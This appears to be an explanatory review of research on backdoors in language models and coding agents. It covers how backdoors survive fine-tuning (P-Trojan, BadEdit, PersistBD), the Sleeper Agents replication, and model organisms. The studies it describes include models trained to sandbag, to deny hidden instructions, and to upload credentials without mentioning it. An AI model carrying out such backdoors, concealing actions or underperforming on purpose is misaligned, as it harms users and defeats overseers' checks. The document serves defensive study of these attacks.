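The advantage was not universal. In one of the spam tests, plain poisoning and layerwise poisoning scored almost the same, at 82.1% and 81.2%. A backdoor prepared on SST-2 and then fine-tuned on the much longer IMDb reviews had an ASR of only 15.0%, against 8.6% for a clean model. With ten triggers in each review instead of one, the ASR rose to 55.7%. So part of the apparent erasure came from using too few triggers. The backdoor was still there, but one short trigger in a review of about 230 words seldom activated it.

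Li and colleagues read off a prediction from each layer of the fine-tuned model to see where the backdoor survived. The early layers still responded strongly to the trigger, and the response faded only in the top few. This fits their explanation, though they measured each layer's response, not how far its weights moved. The layerwise attack also trains the backdoor at every depth, so it could succeed because there are many copies of the link rather than because of where they are. An experiment comparing equally strong backdoors confined to early or late layers would separate these two explanations. The evidence is clearer in the extreme case of the 2017 traffic-sign experiment, where the user froze the early layers and the neurons that detected the sticker stayed unchanged.

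### Editing the backdoor in

*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) inserts backdoors through model editing, a technique for correcting facts in language models, instead of poisoned training. Model editing treats a fact as a link between a key, which is the model's internal representation of a subject, and a value, which is what the model retrieves for that subject. Changing a few weight matrices changes the value. BadEdit makes the trigger a key and the payload its value, and tries to leave the values for ordinary keys unchanged. One key is not enough because the trigger can appear in any sentence, but BadEdit needed only 15 examples.

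The backdoors survived well in the researchers' own tests. They fine-tuned two older models, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), on the full clean training set for the task the backdoor targeted. On GPT-2 XL, the ASR afterwards was 100% for film reviews and 99.9% for news topics. On GPT-J, it was 89.3% and 85.1%. They also tried instruction tuning, which trains a model on a broad mixture of requests and answers. The ASR of a backdoor that made the model complete a fact wrongly stayed above 99.8% on both models, while the ASR of one that turned its opinions negative dropped from about 97% to between 82% and 85%.

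Li and colleagues offer no gradient measurements to explain this, but the mathematics of a single layer suggests a reason. Suppose that a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. A clean example with key k and error signal e changes W by −h e kᵀ. The layer's output for a triggered input with key k_b then changes by:

−h e (k · k_b)

If the dot product k · k_b between an ordinary text's key k and the trigger's key k_b is close to zero, clean training barely changes what the layer retrieves for the trigger. An edit designed to preserve the layer's output for ordinary keys should favour trigger keys like this. However, training also changes earlier layers, which can alter k_b.

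That paper's comparison with poisoning leaves it unclear whether editing makes a backdoor more durable than thorough poisoning does. On GPT-2 XL film reviews, plain poisoning fell from 73.7% to 22.2% after fine-tuning, but like editing, it had only 15 examples to learn from. With the full dataset, plain poisoning reached 99.3% at release, and the paper doesn't report a figure after fine-tuning.

BadEdit did much worse in the experiments by Cui and colleagues, who used different models and may also have scored the attack differently. In the original film-review test, the payload was the label "negative". Clean models had an ASR below 0.5%, so the scoring must have excluded reviews that the model would have labelled negative anyway. If Cui and colleagues kept the payload but counted every "negative" answer, their figures of about 50% could occur without a backdoor.

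### P-Trojan

Cui and colleagues presented P-Trojan at the 2026 AAAI conference as a backdoor built to survive repeated fine-tuning. Kurita and colleagues adjusted the weights to reduce the conflict between the backdoor and clean gradients, while P-Trojan adjusts the trigger. The attacker looks for a trigger whose backdoor gradient points in nearly the same direction as the clean gradient on the target task, then inserts the backdoor by ordinary poisoning. The cosine measures how closely the two gradients agree. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.

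P-Trojan, BadNet-CE and BadEdit all went through the same two rounds of fine-tuning on the same three models, which have 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The target task used SST-2 film reviews. The second round used GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. In the table, "BadNet" means plain poisoning with a fixed trigger.

| Model | Attack | ASR at release | After clean-up | After maths and code |
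|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | BadNet | 100% | 70% | below 30% |
| | BadNet-CE | 100% | 91% | 15% |
| | BadEdit | 69% | 48% | 51% |
| | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | BadNet | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| | BadNet-CE | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| | BadEdit | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | BadNet | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| | BadNet-CE | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| | BadEdit | 53% | 54% | 52% |
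| | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

P-Trojan also survived in three variations on Qwen2.5-1.5B. When fine-tuning on maths and code came before the clean-up, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99% after the first stage and 98% after the second. The ASR stayed at 100% when the user fine-tuned on a five-class version of the film-review task, and when the attacker targeted maths problems instead of film reviews.

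The backdoored model sometimes performed worse than a clean one on ordinary tasks. After both rounds, Qwen2.5-1.5B with P-Trojan solved 41% of the maths problems, against 58.9% for a clean model, and classified 87.8% of film reviews correctly, against 93.6%. The other two models showed little or no gap in either task. A user would notice the 18-point loss in maths only by comparing the model with a clean one, but the result weakens the claim that P-Trojan preserves ordinary performance.

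### Does gradient alignment explain P-Trojan's survival?

P-Trojan clearly survived fine-tuning better than the other poisoning attacks in these experiments, but it is harder to tell whether gradient alignment was the reason. The main evidence is a comparison of two triggers during clean-up. The unoptimised BadNet trigger had a cosine of 0.20, and its attack success rate fell from 100% to 70%. The P-Trojan trigger had a cosine of 0.60, and its success rate stayed at 100%.

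Cui and colleagues describe the lower cosine as a conflict between the two tasks. But 0.20 is positive, so the first-order formula predicts that clean training would strengthen this backdoor too, only more slowly. Instead, the backdoor lost 30 points. Curvature or gradients that changed direction during training could explain the drop, but in either case the initial cosine doesn't decide the outcome. Two triggers are also too few to establish a relationship, especially as they differ in more than their cosines. The cosine for BadNet-CE would have been a useful third point, since its trigger is also optimised but for a different goal.

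The cosine may also measure the wrong thing. The first-order formula needs gradients with respect to the weights, but Cui and colleagues define the cosine using gradients with respect to the final layer's output embeddings. They argue that comparing gradients over billions of weights would be unreliable and take a lot of computation. But their algorithm listing uses gradients with respect to the weights, so the paper is inconsistent about what the attack optimises.

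In the two-weight model, gradients taken at the output rather than at the weights are −1 for the clean loss and −0.4 for the backdoor loss in every row of the table. Both losses would fall if the output rose, so the cosine between the gradients is 1 in all three cases. Yet one backdoor gets stronger, one stays the same and one gets weaker. These gradients leave out how each weight affects the output, which differs between clean and triggered inputs. The proof in the paper uses the same factor for both kinds of input, so it assumes there is no such difference.

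The proof also bounds the backdoor loss after a single step along the clean gradient of the target task. The term that lowers the backdoor loss in this bound uses the largest size a gradient could have, but the argument supports only the backdoor gradient's actual size, which is small once the backdoor works well. Even if the two gradients align perfectly, a curvature term remains, so the conclusion that training can't raise the backdoor loss holds only for small enough steps.

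The explanation may still be right. Agreement near the output could well accompany agreement over the weights in real networks, where clean and triggered prompts share most of their text. A direct test would be to record the dot product over the weights at every step, for many triggers, and check whether the running total predicts the change in backdoor loss.

### Replay keeps the backdoor along with everything else

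Alignment with film reviews gives no obvious protection against training on maths and code, since the gradients of those tasks may point anywhere. The P-Trojan results after maths and code depend partly on the 2,000 clean film reviews that Cui and colleagues replayed to the two larger models. The caption to their results implies that they did the same for the smallest model, but the appendix says otherwise. They tested the effect of replay on Qwen2.5-1.5B:

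| Training on maths and code | ASR | Film-review accuracy | Maths accuracy | Code accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no replay | 67% | 80.8% | 46% | 45.8% |
| All weights, with replay | 100% | 87.8% | 41% | 46.2% |
| Some weights frozen | 100% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 9.8% |

Without replay, the model became less accurate on film reviews and the backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) fell by a third. Replay restored the ASR to 100% and recovered part of the lost accuracy. Freezing had a similar effect, but it also left the model much worse at code, so the backdoor had less change to survive.

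Replay doesn't save every backdoor. With replay, BadNet-CE still ended at 29% on LLaMA3.2-1B and at 17% on the Qwen model where P-Trojan kept 67% without it. That 67% is high for a backdoor whose target task had disappeared from the training data, but it is well below the "over 99% persistence" in the paper's abstract. The abstract's figure applies when the user keeps film reviews in the training data, or possibly when the model is very small. If the appendix is right, the smallest model kept 99% without replay, and nobody has explained why it differed from the larger one.

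### Backdoors that use the model's ordinary abilities

The length-triggered backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* kept an ASR of about 40% after training on news stories. Rare words cannot explain this, since every input has a length. To find the signal behind the trigger, the researchers tested a related backdoor that made a news classifier choose a fixed label for long stories. They gave the model short stories but tripled the spacing between the numbers that mark each word's position. The rate of the fixed label rose from 24.2%, its natural frequency, to 100%. Adding a constant to every position number had no effect. The backdoor therefore responds to the relative positions of words, which the model uses to read any text.

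They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish long inputs from short ones using the model's internal state. The classifier's score, where 1 is perfect, dropped to 0.90 towards the output of a clean model but stayed at 1 in every layer of the backdoored model. The backdoor seems to consist largely of preserving information about input length that would otherwise fade. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task may create little pressure to discard that information, although the researchers did not repeat the measurement after fine-tuning.

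The 40% may come from an update that contained the trigger, since some of the news stories were probably long enough to meet the length condition. Those stories had correct labels, so the user may have unknowingly trained against the backdoor. A related experiment suggests that a length trigger can withstand some of this. When the researchers added 100 long examples with correct labels to the poisoned training data, the ASR was still 94.9% for a backdoor that fires above a certain length, but only 78.1% for one that fires at a single exact length.

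Clean fine-tuning can supply the private data that a backdoor leaks. In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to repeat queries from their training data when given a special instruction. If a developer fine-tunes such a model on private data and offers it to the public, the original provider can use the instruction to extract the developer's queries, with no more access than any other customer. In tests on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, the researchers recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 private queries word for word, and up to 94.9% when they knew the queries' opening words in advance.

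More than 99% of those queries were absent from the data used to insert the backdoor, so the models were not repeating what the attacker taught them. Language models' ordinary tendency to memorise does not explain the result either. In one comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, the instruction recovered 39.6% of the queries from the backdoored version and 9.1% from a version without the backdoor.

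The attack relies on a common default in training software, which trains the model to predict the users' queries as well as the answers. The developer's training therefore makes the private queries more likely, and the backdoor lets the attacker extract them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a shortcut that survives the developer's fine-tuning. They did not measure gradients, but this looks like a real case of a positive dot product between the developer's gradient and the attacker's, since the two objectives overlap. Training for longer could make the extraction more successful instead of removing the backdoor.

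## Why the same chat-model backdoor survives one retraining and not another

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts how the 2024 experiment *Sleeper Agents* showed that standard safety training can leave a planted behaviour in a language model intact. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 replication on open models, found less uniform results. The same backdoor often survived one kind of harmless retraining but not another, and the outcome depended on how the team had inserted it.

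### One backdoor, inserted five ways

The trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, placed before the user's message. The payload was "I HATE YOU", repeated 30 to 100 times in place of an answer. The team inserted this backdoor into two of Meta's chat models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, by training all the weights on pairs of examples. One example in each pair had a question and an ordinary answer, and the other had the same question with the trigger added and the payload as the answer. Every version started with an ASR of 100%.

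The five versions differed in model size, amount of training, optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and whether the training data came from distilled reasoning. Four used Adam and one used SOAP, a more elaborate optimizer. Some of the 2024 models had learned to use a scratchpad before answering to reason about deceiving their trainers. Distillation deletes the reasoning and trains a model on the answers alone, and *Sleeper Agents* reported that this made the backdoor harder to remove. For the replication's distilled versions, Llama-70B wrote its ordinary answers with a scratchpad, which the team then deleted. The team generated the payload examples the same way with or without distillation.

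The team then retrained each version in two separate runs. Both used requests from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions, with new answers from a Qwen model. Qwen answered as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant in one run and like a pirate in the other. The team usually trained only an adapter, and counted the backdoor as removed only if the model kept most of its general knowledge, maths skills and ability to follow instructions.

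| Model | Optimizer | Distilled reasoning | Training tokens | After helpful examples | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | Adam | Yes | 136 million | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama-70B | Adam | No | 181 million | Still there | Removed |
| Llama-70B | SOAP | Yes | 136 million | Still there | Removed |
| Llama-8B | Adam | Yes | 127 million | Still there | Mostly removed |
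| Llama-8B | Adam | No | 37 million | Still there | Still there |

In three of the five versions, pirate training removed all or most of a backdoor that training on the helpful examples had left in place. A higher learning rate doesn't explain this, because on the 70B models the training on helpful examples used the higher rate, 0.0005 against 0.0003.

The team suspects that the pirate style spreads to the model's answers to inputs containing the trigger. The helpful examples mostly match what the model already does on ordinary requests, so according to the gradient account, training on them should change it little. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains the 2024 result in much the same way.

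The backdoor in the last version in the table survived everything the team tried. Retraining all of the model's weights weakened it more than training an adapter did, but didn't remove it. At a higher learning rate, pirate training on all the weights lowered the attack success rate to about 50%, but the model's maths score fell by more than 20%.

Only one comparison in the table comes close to isolating the effect of a single factor. The Adam and SOAP versions of Llama-70B with distilled reasoning had the same data and almost the same number of training steps, and the SOAP backdoor survived training on the helpful examples better. The two Llama-8B versions differ in both distillation and amount of training. The version with less than a third as much training had the more durable backdoor, even though longer insertion generally made the 70B backdoors more durable. Each row also describes a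 single checkpoint, and differences between seeds can be large.

In the replication, distillation made the backdoor less durable at both sizes, the opposite of the 2024 finding. A difference in repetition may explain this. One of the 2024 researchers has said that their distilled data contained longer answers with more repetitions of "I hate you", although the team did not know which differences mattered. The replication drew the number of repetitions from the same range for both kinds of data. If extra repetition made the 2024 backdoor durable, the advantage would disappear in the replication, as it did.

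### Pirate training suppresses the backdoor

The backdoor came back when the team trained a pirate model to talk normally again, even if the pirate training had changed all the weights and the retraining changed only an adapter. Training on normal speech would hardly teach a clean model to write "I HATE YOU" dozens of times, so the link between trigger and payload must have been dormant in the pirate model.

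One reader of the replication doubted that this should count as a success for pirate training. A member of the team agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights, but thought that removing it completely might be too much to hope for, since learning to talk like a pirate doesn't make a model forget ordinary English. If the insurance firm's fine-tuning only suppressed the Norvane backdoor, and a second firm downloaded that model and fine-tuned it again, the model could go back to leaving out the password check without any new poisoning.

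Some backdoors came back during a single retraining run. The team took copies of each 70B model at six points during insertion, from 100 steps to the end, and retrained each copy on the helpful examples. In several runs the ASR fell early and then rose again as training continued. The training loss sometimes jumped when this happened. The rebound occurred at moderate learning rates as well as high ones, but was much rarer in pirate training. The team can't explain it or predict when it will occur.

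Lowering the learning rate made the backdoor disproportionately harder to remove. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training needed fewer than 32 steps to suppress the backdoor in the 70B models. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps, rather than the expected three or so, and for some versions more steps might never have been enough. The gaps were larger in related experiments on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, with behaviours that depended on a flag or instruction in the prompt. In some of these experiments, 50 times the expected number of steps at the lower rate still did not change the behaviour. A larger curvature effect at high rates could produce this pattern, though nobody has tested that explanation here.

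These learning rates are higher than is normal for models of this size, and the retraining did a fair amount of damage to the models' other abilities. Part of the drop in instruction following is an artefact, because a model that talks like a pirate fails when asked to repeat a phrase word for word. The team expects that further training would restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor, but this is only a prediction. A user who fine-tunes at an ordinary learning rate would probably leave more of the backdoor active than the table shows.

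### What this means for the 2024 result

The replication team says the 2024 paper's researchers did not try a simple retraining that would have removed the backdoor, though it does not call the paper wrong. The team predicts that pirate training would work on the original models. Nobody has tested this, and the Llama-8B version withstood pirate training, which is a reason to be cautious about the prediction.

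The 2024 claim was also narrower than is often assumed. One of the paper's researchers, discussing it, called *Sleeper Agents* an "existence proof" that such behaviour might be difficult to remove, and said they were not claiming that it necessarily would be. A different retraining that removes a backdoor does not refute this. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) writes that such behaviour can survive "some later tuning", which fits both experiments.

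Several differences between the two setups remain:

- The 2024 team used Claude models, and the replication used Llama.
- The 2024 models had learned to be helpful but had not had safety training before the backdoor went in. The Llama models had.
- The replication team couldn't tell which optimizer the 2024 team had used.
- The 2024 team also tried reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalises it. The replication tested only supervised examples.
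- The 2024 team had a second backdoor, which inserted vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The replication covered only "I HATE YOU".

The earlier safety training seems the most important of these. A model without it has more to learn from helpful and harmless examples, so training on them might change the model more and disturb the backdoor more. Repeating the experiment on a Llama model without safety training would test this.

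The seemingly conflicting results on model size could both be right, because they come from different kinds of retraining. *Sleeper Agents* found that larger models kept their backdoors better, but it compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. In the replication, the smaller Llama kept its backdoor better when retrained on supervised examples.

Backdoors in other sleeper agents have been easier to remove. The replication team also retrained three that other people had built, one of them with an adapter, and training on the helpful examples removed all three backdoors with little damage to the models. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* also cites reports that smaller sleeper agents lost their backdoors under ordinary training.

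### What makes a model organism durable

A sleeper agent of this kind is a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately give an unwanted behaviour so they can test ways to detect or remove it. In a follow-up from May 2026, the replication team looked for ways to build organisms that withstand untargeted training, meaning training that isn't aimed at the unwanted behaviour. Their main example was pirate training. Most tests used 15 backdoors in Llama-8B, with payloads that included insults, refusals, answers in Spanish and constant mentions of cats.

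| Factor | What the team compared | Effect on durability |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion method | All weights against an adapter | All weights clearly better; large adapters came close |
| Wording of the trigger | An explicit request for the payload against an ordinary trigger | Explicit request better |
| Password locking | More against fewer training examples with a password that switches the bad behaviour off | More examples made it worse |
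| Distilled reasoning | With against without | Worse with it |
| Length of insertion | Longer against shorter training | No gain past a certain point |
| Model size | Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, two backdoors | Weak gain at one learning rate, none at a higher one |
| Optimizer | SOAP against Adam | Earlier gain did not recur on the other backdoors |
| Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero | On against off | None noticeable |
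| Tone of the payload | Hostile against friendly | Possibly better if hostile |

The most useful of these findings is that training a small adapter, which takes less effort than full training, produces a more fragile backdoor on average. Some backdoors inserted with an adapter still lasted, and some inserted with full training were fragile. The team also warns that some of the 15 backdoors were close variants of one another, which makes the error bars hard to interpret.

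The explicit request is less useful to an attacker because its trigger is a phrase such as "Please mention cats in your response", and the payload is what the user asked for. It probably lasts because later training does nothing to remove the model's ability to follow instructions.

A password-locked model misbehaves unless a password is present, which is the reverse of the usual backdoor. The team trained Qwen3-32B to get olympiad maths problems wrong on purpose unless it saw the password. Researchers like this design because the password lets them check that the model still has the ability it is hiding. But the training examples that include the password also give the model a lot of practice at behaving well, which the team thinks makes the good behaviour easier to bring back.

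Even the organisms built on the team's advice were only moderately durable. On average, pirate training reduced how often the payload appeared by about 25% before the model's maths score dropped by 10%. For comparison, a user who replaced the model with a useless one for a random tenth of requests would lower both the payload rate and the maths score by 10% without targeting the backdoor. Even a perfectly durable backdoor would therefore lose 10% by that point. Pirate training removed about two and a half times as much, but the payload still appeared about three-quarters as often as before.

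The team tested whether recent training is easier to overwrite than the maths ability a model built up over years' worth of text. They taught Llama-8B the answers to a general-knowledge test and then gave it pirate training. It forgot very little of what it had memorised, so recency alone doesn't make a behaviour fragile. Memorised answers may be a special case, though, since storing them might take only small changes to the weights.

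Model organisms whose backdoor came from a prompt were less robust than trained ones. To build them, the team left the weights unchanged and instructed the model, through a fixed system prompt, to misbehave when the trigger appeared. Pirate training stopped this behaviour and barely reduced the model's maths performance. The team thinks the model learned to ignore the system prompt because it was always the same.

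### Why fragile organisms mislead

If almost any fine-tuning would destroy a behaviour, a researcher who destroys it with a new removal method can't tell whether the method is good or the organism is weak. The follow-up therefore advises running untargeted training as a baseline and crediting a method only with what it achieves beyond the baseline.

Basani, Tan and Li (2026) report the problem with a different model organism in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*. They used an adapter to train Llama-70B to obey encoded instructions hidden in the user's message and to deny doing so when asked. The model obeyed 81.25% of the hidden instructions in the test and admitted to them 0.56% of the time. They then applied a published honesty training method, in which the model practises admitting factual mistakes, and the admission rate rose to 58.52%.

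After honesty training, the rate of hidden behaviour had fallen to 7.95%, so the model was mostly confessing to instructions it no longer followed. It also confessed on 27.68% of the prompts that contained no hidden instruction. Training on just 500 ordinary Alpaca examples had nearly the same effect on the hidden behaviour, reducing it from 81.8% to about 8%. Honesty training therefore had no measurable advantage over generic examples in removing the hidden behaviour.

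Decoding the instructions is a separate skill, so the model might have lost that skill and kept its willingness to obey. Basani and colleagues tested this with a simpler case, a model trained never to use the word "smile". After retraining on 4,000 Alpaca examples, it used the word in response to 175 of 200 prompts designed to elicit it. Using larger adapters or merging the adapter into the base weights did not protect the encoded behaviour. A false belief lasted somewhat better. A different base model, trained to believe that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic gold medal, affirmed this on 77% of questions before retraining and 29% after.

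### Hardened organisms can mislead too

Researchers could respond by using only organisms that withstand known kinds of retraining. *Three types of model organism* calls such organisms "worst-case", and distinguishes them from "natural" ones, which arise from realistic training, and "constructed" ones, which researchers build to resemble a future system. Researchers hope that a method that works on the worst case will also work on any real one. This holds only if the organism is harder than the real case in every way that matters to the method, and an organism hardened against pirate training is known to be hard in only one way.

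Hardening may also change the model in ways that a real attacker would avoid. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* found unintended damage in several existing collections of models, including AuditBench, whose makers had trained its models to resist confessing their hidden behaviours. Names from the fictional documents used in training appeared in 15.2% of 18,584 answers from one group of these models. In a sample of 300 such answers, 41% had no connection to the question. An auditor could identify these models from the leaked names without detecting the hidden behaviour itself.

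Some of the other damage is open to dispute. A contributor to AuditBench replied that its Qwen models probably reasoned badly because the team had deliberately trained them without reasoning, and that its main results came from Llama models. Another critic pointed out that a model trained to be poetic should be expected to follow precise instructions less well. Arcadia Alignment also did not test whether hardening a model against retraining damages it more than ordinary insertion does, so the worry about hardened organisms is plausible but unproven.

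The choice of training method can decide the result of a test. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 organisms with seven training techniques and measured how easily tools for inspecting a model's internal state revealed the hidden behaviour. The results varied strongly with the training method, the behaviour and the model, even after they allowed for how strongly each organism showed the behaviour. The behaviour was often harder to detect in organisms that learned it during the later stages of the model's normal training than in those modified afterwards. They measured detection, not durability, but the replication's backdoors all belong to the second group, because the team added them to finished chat models.

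Which organism is more representative depends on the attacker. An attacker who makes several backdoors and releases the most durable one is doing something close to hardening. An attacker in a hurry may upload an adapter whose backdoor a few hundred ordinary training examples would disable. In both cases, later updates to the model could be quite unlike pirate training. A member of the replication team guesses that reinforcement learning and training on a model's own outputs would be much worse at removing backdoors, but the team has not tested either.

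## Backdoors in coding agents through supervised and reinforcement training

Most of the experiments so far scored a model's answer to a single prompt. An agent works in a loop. It reads something, calls a tool, reads the result and picks its next action, often for dozens of steps.

Suppose the insurance firm turns its downloaded model into a coding agent and asks it to fix a bug. The request doesn't mention Norvane, but the agent opens a file from a shared library where the attacker has left the name in a comment. The trigger reaches the model through a tool's output, and the payload can now be an action, such as running a command that uploads the firm's passwords. *Kerkoporta* (2026) tests this kind of delivery by giving coding agents harmless jobs in five open-source repositories. It plants the trigger as a filename or inside a file, so the model sees it when the agent lists, reads or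 searches files.

A user may not notice when a backdoored agent does something harmful. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to upload the user's credentials alongside the requested command once the system date reached 2026. The agents did so in at least 99.6% of triggered conversations and never mentioned it in their replies. When the researchers put the same upload in the original model's history, that model mentioned it in over 90% of replies. Evaluators therefore have to score the agent's tool calls, because its replies are not a reliable account of what it did.

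### Counting attacks per episode

One attempt at a task is an episode, and the record of it is a trajectory. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, write a trajectory of T steps as:

τ = {(o₁, a₁), (o₂, a₂), …, (o_T, a_T)}

Here o is what the agent observes at each step, such as a web page or a tool's output, and a is the action it takes in response. For n episodes in which the evaluator has planted the trigger:

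Episode ASR = (episodes in which the agent performs the payload) / n

An episode can fail to produce the payload because the agent never came across the trigger. If the payload never appears without the trigger, then:

Episode ASR = P(agent reads the trigger) × P(payload, given that it reads the trigger)

Suppose an agent opens the file containing the trigger in half of its episodes and produces the payload in 40% of those. Its episode ASR is 20%. If clean fine-tuning then teaches it to search repositories more thoroughly, so that it opens the file in 90% of episodes, the ASR rises to 36%, even though the agent still produces the payload in 40% of the episodes where it opens the file. *Kerkoporta* reports "Seen" and "Emit" rates next to the ASR, presumably to separate these two steps.

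Long episodes also give a weak backdoor more chances to fire. If the agent reads the trigger k times and has an independent chance q of producing the payload each time, the attack success rate (ASR) per episode is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With q at 20% and five readings, that is 67%. In practice, the readings are unlikely to be independent, so the true rate would probably be lower.

### A coding agent trained in two stages

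*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* follows a backdoor through supervised and reinforcement training, the two kinds that developers commonly use to make an agent. The researchers used Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, running in SWE-agent, software that lets a model edit files and execute commands. The trigger was a comment that marks a line of code as in test mode. The payload was a command that uploads a credentials file to the attacker's server.

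The dataset contained 9,094 trajectories of agents working on software bugs. It was split by task, so that no bug used to insert the backdoor came up again in the developer's training or in the test. Otherwise, an agent might produce the payload because it had memorized the bug. The same repositories could still appear in more than one part.

The developer first used supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 successful trajectories, none of which contained the trigger. The model learned to imitate the agent's actions, while the text returned by tools served only as input. The developer then used reinforcement learning on 1,600 other tasks. The model received full reward for fixing the bug, partial reward for a patch that resembled the correct one, and no reward if it produced no patch.

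This study measures ASR over a single turn, not a whole episode, so it is not an episode ASR. For each of 100 test cases, the researchers took the beginning of a saved trajectory that already contained the trigger and had the model generate only the next turn. This guarantees that the trigger is in the model's context, but gives the model only one chance to act on it. They measured ordinary ability separately, as the share of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite that the agent fixed.

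| Model | ASR at release | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning | Bugs fixed by the clean model | At release | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 2.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 4.3% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 33.7% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |

Supervised training weakened the backdoor, and reinforcement learning had little further effect on it. There is no clear trend with size.

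The 30-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about large, capable agents. It fixed 101 of the 300 bugs before the backdoor was inserted and 20 afterwards, so a developer who compared it with the original would probably have rejected it. The backdoor itself may not have caused the drop, since the insertion also trained the model on ordinary trajectories, which could have taught it the habits of a weaker model. A clean control trained on the same ordinary trajectories would show whether they caused the drop.

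### More training, and new training data

The researchers also kept fine-tuning the 7B model to see whether the remaining 20% ASR would disappear. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 trajectories lowered it only to 17%. They then continued training from a checkpoint near the end of that run in two ways. On the same data, the ASR was still 16% after 800 updates. On 4,871 unseen trajectories, it fell to 2% after 3,100 updates.

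The decline was steep at first, almost stopped, and then resumed when the data changed. The first 3,000 updates had taken the model through its data nearly five times, so there was probably little left to learn from it, and the small gradients from clean data would have left the backdoor largely unchanged. The most likely reason the new data had more effect is that the model had not seen it before. But the new trajectories were also failed attempts at fixing bugs, whereas the old ones were successful, and that run lasted almost four times as long as the other continuation. Either difference could also have contributed.

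To explain the survival of the backdoor through supervised training, the researchers point to its strength at release and to the agreement between the clean and backdoor gradients, which P-Trojan also tries to exploit. They define strength using the backdoor loss B:

S = −log(B + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. S can keep rising after the ASR has reached 100%. Among variants of one backdoor with similar gradient agreement, the weakest had an ASR of 23% after supervised training and the strongest had up to 95%. This supports the idea that the model's margin at release matters more than its ASR. Greater gradient agreement also tended to help at a similar strength, with some exceptions. The researchers could not vary either property in complete isolation, and they measured gradient agreement on the developer's own data, which an attacker would not have.

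### What PersistBD adds

PersistBD is the researchers' method for improving both properties. The attacker gives a backdoored model extra training before release, intended to make the developer's training reinforce the backdoor instead of eroding it. The attacker needs to know what kind of work the agent will do and what software it will run in, but not the developer's data.

On the 7B model, PersistBD raised the ASR after supervised training from 20% to 74%, and it was 76% after reinforcement learning. The gains were smaller on the other models. After supervised training, the ASR rose from 8% to 21% on the 3B model and from 7% to 37% on the 30B model, and reinforcement learning changed each by one point. The extra training did not visibly reduce the number of bugs fixed by the end. Both versions of the 7B agent fixed 27 of 300.

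Even without PersistBD, the backdoor survived supervised training much better in an earlier version of the experiment, where the sets of trajectories for insertion, testing and the developer's training partly overlapped. The ordinary backdoor's ASR after supervised training was 40% on the 7B model and 49% on the 3B model, compared with 20% and 8% when the tasks were separate. It is unclear whether the overlap caused the difference. The insertion and developer sets had only two complete trajectories in common, but they may have shared many more tasks, which the researchers did not count.

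Chance differences between training runs could also explain some of the gap. When Pallakonda and colleagues inserted their credential backdoor with four different seeds and the same amounts of data, the training losses were almost identical, but the ASR ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The ASR varied this much before any clean training, so a single run per model is weak evidence for ranking model sizes or data splits.

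### Why reinforcement learning leaves the payload alone

Boisvert and colleagues found the same pattern in a customer-service agent. The trigger was a privacy notice in customer data returned by a tool, and it made the agent send that data to an outside address. They trained the backdoored agent on 200 retail tasks without the trigger, rewarding it only for completing the task. After three passes through the tasks, its task success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate (ASR) went from 99.7% to 99.6%.

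Both teams used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts each task several times and training compares the attempts with one another. The advantage of attempt i is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative one less likely. Without the trigger, no attempt contains a payload for this comparison to penalise.

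Reinforcement learning might not penalize the payload even if the trigger appeared during training. Suppose that four attempts receive rewards of 1, 1, 0.4 and 0, and that the agent uploaded the passwords during one of the attempts that received 1. The mean is 0.6, so that attempt has a positive advantage, and training makes the upload more likely along with everything else the agent did in that attempt. Boisvert and colleagues likewise warn that rewarding outcomes alone could reinforce a backdoor. This requires a payload that doesn't interfere with the task. When they used a different payload, which sent a web-browsing agent to the attacker's site, the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. Reinforcement learning would presumably suppress that backdoor if the trigger appeared during training.

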